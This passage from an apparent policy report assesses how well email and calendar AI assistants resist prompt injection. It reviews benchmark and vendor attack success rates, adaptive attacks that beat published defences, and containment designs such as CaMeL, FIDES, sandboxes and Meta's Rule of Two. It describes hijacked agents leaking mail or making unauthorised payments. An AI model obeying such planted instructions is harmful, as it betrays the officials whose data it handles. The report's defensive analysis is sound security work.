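| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 6% |
| GLM-5 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2% |

The ranking is rough because there were so few runs. If the 50 cases were a random sample of attacks, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 34% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from under 0.1% to 11% for Claude. The gap between those two is probably real, but the order of the others could easily be due to chance.

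Attacks through group chats worked every time on all five models. OpenClaw had labelled messages from anyone in the group "user", the same as its owner's requests. A model trained to obey the user can't guard against a stranger's instructions if the application labels them as the user's. A ministry should therefore ask its supplier how the application labels text from each source, as well as which model it uses.

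Zhao and colleagues also built a defence that combines a filter on incoming text with fixed rules that allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence stopped every attack in the test, and it interfered with only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But they wrote seven of the rules for the resources in their own test, and they warn against treating the result as a general claim of safety.

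Neither LivePI nor the email contest would have counted a false summary as a success, because both measured only what the agent did.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A fixed test measures how well a defence handles existing attacks. The defence's developers can study those attacks and may unintentionally tune the defence to them. A spy looks at the defence first and then writes a message to get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

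*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The criticism comes partly from within the industry, since several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they beat was Google's Model Armor.

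| Defence | How it works | Fixed test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the fetched text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 2% | 96% |
| AttriGuard | Checks each tool call | 0% | 6.6% |

The last row comes from He and colleagues' own test, and the others come from Nasr and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters, of which three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The researchers still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

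Human attackers did even better than automated ones. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A defence that withstands automated attacks may therefore still fail against people.

Results from the email contest support the same conclusion. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails against models that had not taken part, using no filters and counting any unauthorised message as a successful attack. GPT-5, which had failed at most 0.2% of the time in other tests of agents, failed 22.8% of the time. SecAlign's failure rate rose from under 5% to 32%. Nobody had adapted the emails to either model, so even a fixed test can reveal weaknesses that a less varied one misses.

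AttriGuard is a partial exception, failing 6.6% of the time against an adaptive attack on Google's Gemini 2.5. Rival defences tested in the same way failed between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time. In this attack, which He and colleagues based on the methods of Nasr and colleagues, the attacker knew the user's exact request and could watch the agent's responses. A foreign spy normally couldn't do either.

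He and colleagues tested AttriGuard, their own defence, using automated attacks. MELON, an earlier defence that also runs the model twice and compares the tool calls, failed 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of it. It would be sensible not to rely on AttriGuard's reported figure until outsiders, including human attackers, have tried to beat it.

### What the AI companies report

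AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's cards give the most useful detail on planted instructions. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.8, unlike others, reports separate results for each kind of software the agent works in.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker made. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt at a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

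Resistance depends just as much on the setting. According to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

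Anthropic's later results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. VentureBeat had reported a 31% attack success rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent before safeguards, in a test that also had professional attackers working on 129 web environments. In Gray Swan's more general test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

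| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% |
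| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not given by The Decoder | 0% |

Rows from different tests are not comparable. Opus 4.8 looks worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, probably because its test was harder.

The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but the true attack success rate could be higher. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes 5% of the time. Real attackers also choose their attacks instead of drawing them at random. Anthropic's result applies to its own software, so a ministry that uses Opus 5 inside another company's email product may not get the same protection.

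The closest thing to a government result comes from Gray Swan's work with the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that single attack attempts against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time across 19 scenarios, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. Even after 100 attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview was close to zero. The test, Agent Red Teaming, counts harms such as leaks of confidential data and unauthorised payments. Zhao and colleagues explain that Gray Swan keeps most of its attacks private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them.

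OpenAI and Google publish less evidence on how well their models resist planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection together in about a page. In the Gray Swan comparison of Opus 4.5 with its rivals, attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but both companies have since replaced those models.

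PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a newer test built around office work, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark to have had any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells AI security services, so it has an interest in making its test look powerful. If the claim is true, it also means that Gemini 4 Carbon withstood the other benchmarks PromptArmor knew about.

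Any of these figures can go out of date within months. Anthropic published another *System Card* (2026) on 1 September, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A ministry should ask for results on the exact model in the product it will use, with the number of attempts stated.

### Two hundred messages

Suppose a hostile service sends $n$ messages and each one succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

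$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 200 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 98% | Almost 100% |

If each message has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the attacker reaches an even chance of at least one success after about $0.69/p$ messages, which is roughly 690 at 0.1% and 140 at 0.5%. Even 200 messages is not many, since an attacker could send that number by emailing one ambassador four times a week for a year or 200 officials once each. Far more malicious mail than that already gets past the House of Representatives' filters.

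Real attempts are not independent, however, as Anthropic's figures show. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a series of 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once about 99% of the time, instead of the measured 63%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, the formula would have predicted a 79% success rate after eight attempts, but reaching that rate in the test took 200.

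The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Imagine that half of all assistants are immune and the other half fall for 1% of messages. The average chance per message is 0.5%, and the formula predicts that 200 messages will succeed 63% of the time. In fact they never succeed against the immune half and succeed 87% of the time against the others, which averages to 43%. In general, if $p$ varies from one assistant to another, then

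$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^n$$

so the formula overstates the average risk. This is little comfort to an ambassador whose assistant belongs to the vulnerable half, and she has no easy way to find out whether it does.

Attackers can also succeed more often than independent attempts would predict, because they learn from their failures. At the success rate of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's original emails, 45 independent attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have succeeded in about 26% of scenarios. When a second model rewrote the emails after each failure, the attack eventually succeeded in nearly every scenario.

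An attacker who emails a real ambassador gets little feedback, because the ambassador's assistant doesn't report back to strangers. But a foreign service can buy the same commercial product and test its drafts privately. Even if it needed hundreds of unsuccessful drafts, as teams in the email contest did, the ministry would never see them, and the first message it received might already have a high chance of working. However, a clumsy attempt can alert the security staff, who may block the sender and strengthen the filter, making later attempts less likely to work.

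Officials who use the same assistant are exposed to the same weaknesses. Suppose an attacker sends one message containing planted instructions to 200 officials, and each assistant has a 0.5% chance of following them. If the assistants failed independently, the attacker would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one mailbox. If they all responded identically, that chance would be only 0.5%, but the attacker would get into all 200. The average number of mailboxes lost is one in both cases. A ministry could probably contain the theft of one mailbox, but losing 200 at once would expose most of its correspondence.

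## Which system designs hold when the model is deceived?

If one planted message in several hundred can succeed, a ministry should plan for an assistant to follow an attacker's instructions at some point. Some system designs assume this will happen and use ordinary software to limit what a deceived model can do, so an attacker gains much less from finding more persuasive wording.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current kinds of model, so they propose agents that do fewer things.

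### The planner and the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner receives the ambassador's request and can call tools, but never sees the text of an email. The reader sees the emails but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's summary under a name such as "summary 1", and the planner can use that name to have the summary shown to the ambassador without seeing its text.

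A planted instruction can then deceive only the reader, which can't search, send or delete anything. But the reader can still return a false answer that the plan may depend on. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, repeats an example that Google DeepMind's researchers used to show this flaw in his design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Planted text in the notes could make the reader return the attacker's address, so the document would go to the wrong person even though every step was one the user wanted.

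Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that restrict agents in different ways:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
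| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer about its own item |
| Dual model | A planner has the tools and a reader sees the text | Corrupt what the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, which software then runs | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's text once it has served its purpose | Act through whatever remains in the input |

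For an email and calendar assistant, they consider fixed plans, the dual model and written programs. They expect these designs to reduce usefulness only slightly, because a stranger's message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes or in what order.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, deals with the risk that an assistant sends email to the wrong address. Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

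1. The planner sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language: get the last email, ask the reader for Bob's address, and send the reminder there.
2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, just as the email does.
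4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and the records of everything in it. Reading mail might always be allowed, while sending might require a trusted address. If the address is unfamiliar, the software can ask the user.

The policy is a small piece of code that either allows the call or refuses it with a reason (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

CaMeL offers two kinds of protection. First, untrusted text may affect which of the program's existing branches the software follows, but it can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. If the program has no step that forwards mail, no email can make the assistant forward mail. Second, every call in the program must also satisfy the policy.

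Both assume that the user's request is genuine, that the software records sources correctly, and that someone has written policies that fit the ministry's work. An ambassador who pastes a stranger's text into the request loses much of the benefit. DeepMind's researchers also left a formal proof for later. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, because a program can reveal a secret through the choices it makes as well as by copying it.

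Users can also remove the protection unintentionally. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that let the file's contents determine which of the available tools to use, and two attacks succeeded. An ambassador who tells her assistant to "do whatever the ministry's email says" is giving a similar instruction.

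### FIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and restricts where it may go. CaMeL's records are one form of it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes another, a Microsoft research system called FIDES.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One shows whether the data is trusted, and the other can list the people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read the result.

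CaMeL's planner writes its program in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planner only a name for it, along with any trusted parts of the result.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden text, for example on whether an email contains a meeting request. A reader can answer that question, and the software can restrict its answer to yes or no. Planted text might make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction.

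FIDES can enforce two main rules before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision rests on trusted information, and it may send information only to people allowed to see it. The second rule alone wouldn't stop planted text from triggering a message, but it would keep that message from carrying a secret to an outsider. A policy can also be more selective, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body.

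Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. Let $g$ be the effect of a particular series of steps. Then

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

where $=_L$ means "looks the same to an outsider". For any given series of steps, the outsider sees the same result whatever the secrets are.

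The guarantee doesn't cover what the outsider can infer from the agent's actions. If the assistant accepts a meeting only when the ministry's instructions mention tariffs, an outsider who knows this can learn from the acceptance that they do. Costa and colleagues thought a rule against this would be too restrictive in practice. They also exclude clues such as timing, and they assume that the labels are correct and that the attacker can't watch the traffic between the application and the model.

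FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats the answer shown to the user as harmless. This is a serious omission for an office assistant, because EchoLeak got data out through an image in an answer. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can also check answers. An ambassador's assistant should either do that or display only plain text.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), whose original version has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. The tasks use simulated office, banking, travel and workplace messaging (Slack) accounts.

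Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the planner stopped most of the attacks and the policies were needed to stop the rest. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when not under attack.

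| Tasks | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (mail, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but the basic agent was also subject to policies. The simple average of task completion across the four settings falls from 84% for an undefended agent to 50% for FIDES.

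The loss was smaller for office work, which is closest to what an ambassador needs. Costa and colleagues classified 95% of the office tasks as ones in which the agent can choose its steps without looking at what the tools return. Only about 56% of the banking tasks fit that description, because many of them involve reading a bill or letter and acting on it. The loss disappeared when the office agents were under attack, with FIDES completing 64% of the users' tasks and the undefended agent 63%.

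The most useful figures on CaMeL come from other researchers who reran it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59, but a few attacks succeeded against it. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

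Garby and colleagues got a similar result on the banking tasks. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with policies off. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a user asks an agent to pay whatever a document says, a policy that stops untrusted text from controlling payments has to block the request. An agent could complete many of these tasks by asking the user to confirm.

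Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL with an undefended system using five models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL without policies. Across 949 attacks on each model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

GPT-5.5 got a perfect score of zero in that test with no defence, so such a score on these fixed attacks doesn't show that a design is sound. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

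Adaptive attacks are harder to stop than fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite planted text after seeing which attempts worked. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini near zero. Four of them were weaker against the adaptive attacks, including a filter whose attack success rate rose from zero to 28%. Only Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those the user's request needs, held.

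### The ambassador's request under these rules

The ambassador asks for a summary of the overnight mail and suggested times for the meetings people have requested. A planner can write the whole plan before anything opens the mail: fetch last night's messages, have the reader summarise them and list the meeting requests, look up her free hours, match the requests to those hours, and show her the result.

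| Possible step | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the new mail and her free hours | Passes | Her request needs both |
| Summarise the mail for her | Passes | The reader has no tools, and only she sees the result |
| Search for the negotiating instructions because an email says to | Doesn't happen | The plan has no such step |
| Forward mail abroad, or cancel the morning's session | Doesn't happen | The plan has no such step |
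| Send suggested times to the people who asked | The policy decides | The addresses came from emails, and the times reveal part of her calendar |
| Send a reply that quotes another message | The policy decides | The quoted text may have a smaller audience |

The last two steps go beyond what she asked for this morning, but she might well ask for them next. Suppose a foreign delegate writes to her, and the assistant drafts a reply that quotes an email from her minister. In their tests, Costa and colleagues took an email's audience to be its sender and recipients. By that rule, the audience for the draft is

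$$\{\text{ambassador}, \text{minister}\} \cap \{\text{ambassador}, \text{delegate}\} = \{\text{ambassador}\}$$

The delegate isn't in that set, so the software blocks the reply. This is right if the minister's email contains her fallback terms, but wrong if it contains a public statement she wants the ambassador to pass on. The software can't distinguish the two cases unless someone has labelled the statement as public. The ministry could let staff add these labels, or the software could prompt the ambassador to decide each time.

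A strict policy would also block the suggested meeting times, because they come from her private calendar. The ministry would probably want an exception that releases only the start and end of a free slot. Each such exception makes the assistant more useful, but someone has to check that it doesn't release more than intended.

These designs work best when the request is specific. If the ambassador says "deal with this morning's mail", the planner can't choose the steps without knowing what the senders are asking for. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users let the content determine which action to take. They add that people usually leave at least some details to the agent. An office that wants this protection may therefore have to make its requests more specific.

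### What a deceived reader can still do

The model that reads the email can still write a false summary, because neither CaMeL nor FIDES checks whether a sentence is true. Costa and colleagues didn't count an attack as successful if the planted text changed the wording of an output but didn't alter the agent's actions or leak anything.

The map-reduce pattern can limit this damage. If a separate model instance reads each of the forty messages, the hostile message can falsify only its own entry and can't rewrite or hide the minister's. However, the ambassador would get forty short entries, and the assistant couldn't point out contradictions between messages. If another model merged the entries into one summary, planted text might pass into it from the hostile entry. The software should therefore display the entries separately, each under its sender's name.

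Planted text can also influence which meeting the assistant recommends. The reader may label a lobbyist's request as urgent, and the software will offer the lobbyist the best slot without departing from the plan. A persuasive letter could sway a human secretary in the same way. The assistant could reduce the risk by ranking requests on facts held in the ministry's own systems, such as whether the sender is an accredited diplomat, and ignoring claims of urgency in the message.

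The most serious remaining risk is a harmful act that the policy permits. Garby and colleagues built an agent with strict information-flow control, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. Both involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The agent had permission to pay and followed the altered instructions. Garby and colleagues note that other systems failed on the same kind of case, and regard it as a limit of the whole approach.

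A policy that allows all mail within the ministry could create the same problem for an ambassador's office. It would keep secrets from leaving the ministry directly, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker might want the assistant to write to one of the ambassador's colleagues. A message in the ambassador's name could ask the colleague to approve something sensitive or ignore a security warning.

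### Where the separation breaks down

An office assistant may consist of several agents, such as one each for mail, calendar and files, and a coordinator that instructs them. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can fail even when every agent in it runs CaMeL. The coordinator may include text from an email in its instruction to another agent. The receiving agent treats the whole instruction as its user's request, so any planted text reaches its planner as trusted input. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their test worked this way.

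The remedy is to give the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and have the software block any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack succeeded after that change. On a different benchmark, which tests teams of agents on professional tasks, the change lowered task completion by only 3.2 percentage points more than CaMeL alone did. A ministry buying an assistant made of several agents should ask how the agents pass text to each other, even if the supplier says that each one is secure.

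These designs also seem to help less when an agent has very general tools. *INFUSE* (2026) tested versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted for agents that run operating system commands. Across five models, neither clearly reduced the attack success rate. This result applies only to those adaptations, but a plausible explanation is that a planner can rule out very little when a tool can run almost any command. An ambassador's assistant needs only a few narrow tools, and one that can only look up free hours, for example, is hard to misuse.

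### What a sandbox adds

When an assistant runs code to analyse a spreadsheet from an email, the planner can't predict everything the code might do, especially if a model writes it after reading the attachment. A sandbox limits the files the code can open and the network connections it can make. If the sandbox contains only that spreadsheet and has no network access, hijacked code can't reach the rest of the mailbox or contact an outside server.

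Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox with only the necessary connections for any agent that runs code. In their example of a database assistant, the sandbox doesn't make the assistant less useful. The sandbox's output can still contain private information or false figures, so the rules on who may receive information should apply to that output too.

Sandboxes can also fail. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs used one Word document to break out of Microsoft Copilot's sandbox, in an attack called ChatMate. One of the ReLeak flaws was also in a sandbox. Keeping the mailbox's access token and any unneeded files outside the sandbox is safer, because code that escapes then has less to take with it.

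### Costs and newer designs

CaMeL makes the models process more text, which raises the price and usually the waiting time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent on a typical AgentDojo task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports figures that work out at about 1.9 times as much text in total, on just 17 tasks. FIDES needed far more text than CaMeL.

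A ministry can probably afford to process two or three times as much text for a few senior officials. Lost usefulness is a bigger obstacle, but better models reduce it. FIDES completed 41% of AgentDojo's travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at greater length. On the benchmark for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those tests ran without policies, which would have blocked more tasks.

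Several newer designs try to keep the protection while completing more tasks. Garby and colleagues' agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on. Its plans can explicitly approve a piece of untrusted data for a particular use, so someone can review that decision. Garby and colleagues also proved the system's main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The proofs don't cover a plan that approves the wrong data, and both successful attacks relied on such an approval.

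CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before any of it runs. It translates the program into a model of every path the program could take, then tests that model against rules about the order of actions. A ministry could require, for instance, that no message is sent before the ambassador approves it. If a path breaks the rule, the software returns that path to the planner so it can correct the program. CaMeL alone would find the problem only when it reached the forbidden step, perhaps after a lot of wasted work. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in order to check them, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

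A simpler rule might suit existing products better. The system withdraws the risky tools as soon as the assistant reads anything untrusted, and doesn't restore them during that request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that this prevents planted text from causing leaks, under certain assumptions about how the model obeys that text. The proof covers only agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, not ordinary agents, which choose each tool call as they go. It also doesn't cover harmful acts that leak nothing, such as cancelling a meeting. Under this rule, the ambassador could still get her morning summary, but she would have to make a separate request to send a reply. That request would have to start without the old emails in its input, because including them would bring back the risk.

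Other developers accept a weaker guarantee in return for more completed tasks. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, describes a system that uses fixed checks where it can and a language model to judge unclear cases. The system completed 87.6% of AgentDojo's tasks and let 0.34% of attacks succeed. An attacker can still try to fool the model that judges the unclear cases.

All these results come from research systems. Microsoft has published code for FIDES, and an implementation of CaMeL is also available, so suppliers could build on either. Microsoft's researchers developed FIDES, but that is not evidence that Copilot uses it. A ministry can ask its supplier whether the model that reads outside mail can also call tools, and whether software outside the model checks who will receive each message. If the supplier can describe only better training and filters, the assistant's safety still depends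 on the model not being deceived.

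## Which permissions and approvals limit the damage?

Most ministries will buy an assistant instead of building one, so they can't choose how its planner and reader work. They can still decide what it may read, where it may send information, and when it needs a person's approval.

### Limits an administrator can set

| Limit | Harm it reduces | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail but not send it | Forged replies and theft by email | Answering mail and accepting meetings |
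| Chosen folders only | Theft of anything kept elsewhere | Searching the whole mailbox |
| Short-lived access tokens | Use of a stolen token weeks later | Unattended work after the token expires |
| Approved recipients only | Theft by email to a stranger | Replying to new contacts |
| Drafts instead of sent mail | Messages the official never saw | Replies while she is in a meeting or asleep |
| No outside web content | Theft through images and web requests, and planted text on web pages | Checking the news or a visitor's background |
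| Separate agents for public and private mail | Theft of private mail through a public letter | Answering a public letter from private files |

Not every product offers all of these. For example, none of the Gmail scopes listed earlier covers just one folder, so the assistant's own software would have to enforce that limit.

Blocking the "send" tool prevents forged replies, but it protects secrets only if the assistant has no other way to send data out. The restriction can also lapse without anyone at the ministry deciding to lift it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may add a new action to a read-only connection, and recommends keeping such actions off until someone has reviewed them.

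Restricting an assistant to certain folders reduces what it can leak by any route if it is deceived. The ambassador could let it read her travel arrangements but not the folder with her negotiating instructions. She would still have to file carefully, because a colleague's reply quoting the instructions would arrive in her inbox, where the assistant might read it before she moved it.

Short-lived tokens mainly help against someone who steals the token. They do little against planted instructions, which take effect while the assistant is working and its token is valid. Short-lived tokens also make it easier to clean up after an attack. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way, so an administrator who discovers a hijacked assistant has to do both.

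Restricting the assistant to a list of approved recipients works better for a business than for an embassy. A company can leave its competitors off the list, but an ambassador may write every day to the delegation that most wants her fallback terms. If the list includes that delegation, the assistant can send them the terms. If it includes only ministry staff, she has to send her diplomatic mail herself, and a forged message could still reach a colleague. Allowing the assistant only to draft messages avoids this choice, provided she reads each draft before sending it.

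An embassy can use two separate agents to answer routine public letters automatically without exposing the ambassador's mail. One agent can send replies to the public but can't open her mailbox, while a second can read her mailbox but can't send anything. Connecting both accounts to one conversation, as ChatGPT allows, would undo this separation.

### What governments advise

In May 2026, the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Two of its examples of excessive permission come from office work: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. The agencies recommend giving each agent the narrowest access its task needs, replacing permanent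 credentials with ones that expire when the task ends, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that rules out an agent in the ambassador's main mailbox. A read-only summariser arguably falls outside the advice, because the agencies define agentic AI by its ability to take actions, but it would still read sensitive mail.

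The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and short-lived credentials where possible. It also tells organisations to block network connections by default and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. It advises them to count all of an agent's access, including OAuth approvals that open a mailbox, when they estimate how much damage the agent could do. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

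In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for and recovering from incidents in which an AI agent goes wrong, according to Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for combining these limits. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

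- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Willison's three conditions for data theft partly inspired the rule, but property C is broader than his condition that the assistant can send information out. It also covers "changing state", such as cancelling a meeting or deleting a file, even if no information leaves.

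An agent that needs all three shouldn't work on its own, according to Meta. A person has to approve what it does, or the organisation needs some other reliable check. The ambassador's assistant would have all three if it read outside mail, searched her private correspondence and sent replies. Meta's rule leaves her three ways to restrict it:

| Properties | What the assistant could do | Harm that survives |
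|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read all her mail and write drafts, but send only to trusted recipients or after she approves | False summaries, misleading messages to colleagues, and bad drafts that she approves |
| B and C | Search her mail and send replies, but read messages only from trusted senders | Instructions from a trusted sender's stolen account, or in a message that a colleague forwards |
| A and C | Answer strangers from a public mailbox, with no private data | False or embarrassing replies in the embassy's name |

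Properties A and B together fit her morning request best, since she wants a summary and some proposed times. The ministry has to check carefully for property C, however, because EchoLeak showed that Copilot had it through automatic image loading.

Limiting the assistant to B and C (access to private data and the ability to act) would rule out untrusted input and so cut it off from most foreign governments' mail. If the assistant instead has A and C, so that it can read untrusted input and act but has no access to sensitive systems or private data, Meta expects planted text to have "no meaningful impact", and gives the example of an agent in a test environment. That is too optimistic for an embassy, where a false reply from an official address could cause a diplomatic incident. One could count the address as a sensitive system, but then the agent that handles public mail has all three properties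 and needs supervision.

Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. The assistant could start without access to private data while it reads news websites, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the ambassador's files. Text planted on a website could still distort its answer, but couldn't make it send the files anywhere. If the agent instead starts a new session, it must begin with fresh input and no stored memory from the old one.

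The rule does not prevent false summaries, as Meta acknowledges. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That classification may be fair for a shopping assistant, but not for one that briefs an ambassador during negotiations.

### The Copilot label failure

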